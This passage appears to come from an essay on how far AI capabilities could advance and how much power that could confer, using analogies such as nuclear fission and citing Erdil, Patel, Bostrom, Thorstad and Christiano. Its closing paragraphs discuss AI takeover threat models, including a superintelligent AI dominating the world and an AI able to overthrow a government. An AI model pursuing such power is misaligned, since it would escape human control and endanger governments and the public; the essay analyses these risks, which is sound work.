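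Erdil takes the prospect of full automation seriously. His median date for it is 2040, whereas a section of an earlier interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", referring to AI with general human-level ability. Both men accept that AI will keep improving and that fishing-out occurs. They disagree about whether AI can add to research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

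### Headroom and power over rivals

Even a correct estimate of headroom would not show how powerful AI could become, because the size of a technical improvement does not determine how much advantage it gives. A country with perfect electric motors would have almost no advantage over a rival using the most efficient motors built so far. A perfect heat pump would be a much larger improvement, but its inventor would mostly gain customers. In financial trading, by contrast, messages already travel close to the speed of light, yet the firm whose order arrives a microsecond earlier may win the whole trade.

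The largest advantages can come from fields that a survey of existing machines would miss. In early 1938, an expert on explosives could have said correctly that chemistry offered little more energy per kilogram than TNT, but would have been badly wrong to treat this as a limit on bombs. Researchers discovered nuclear fission that December, and splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases nearly 20 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT.

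This shows that how much familiar technologies can still improve is a poor guide to the most power a designer could gain, though it doesn't show that another such discovery remains to be made. In cryptography today, one discovery could matter a great deal, because a way to break a widely used code would expose everyone who relies on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to codes designed to resist quantum computers.

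An advantage also depends on how long rivals take to catch up. Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another. The leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The rate of progress can therefore matter more than the final limit.

Bostrom warns that one superintelligent AI could come to dominate the world. Thorstad also points out that slower progress would give rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to respond. He argues that people who predict a catastrophe without explosive growth must explain in much more detail how AI could cause one. He adds that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of a catastrophe on the scale they predict.

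To overthrow a government, an AI would need abilities that the government could not match or block in time, but it would not need to improve on the best motors or solar cells. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary by Patel that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
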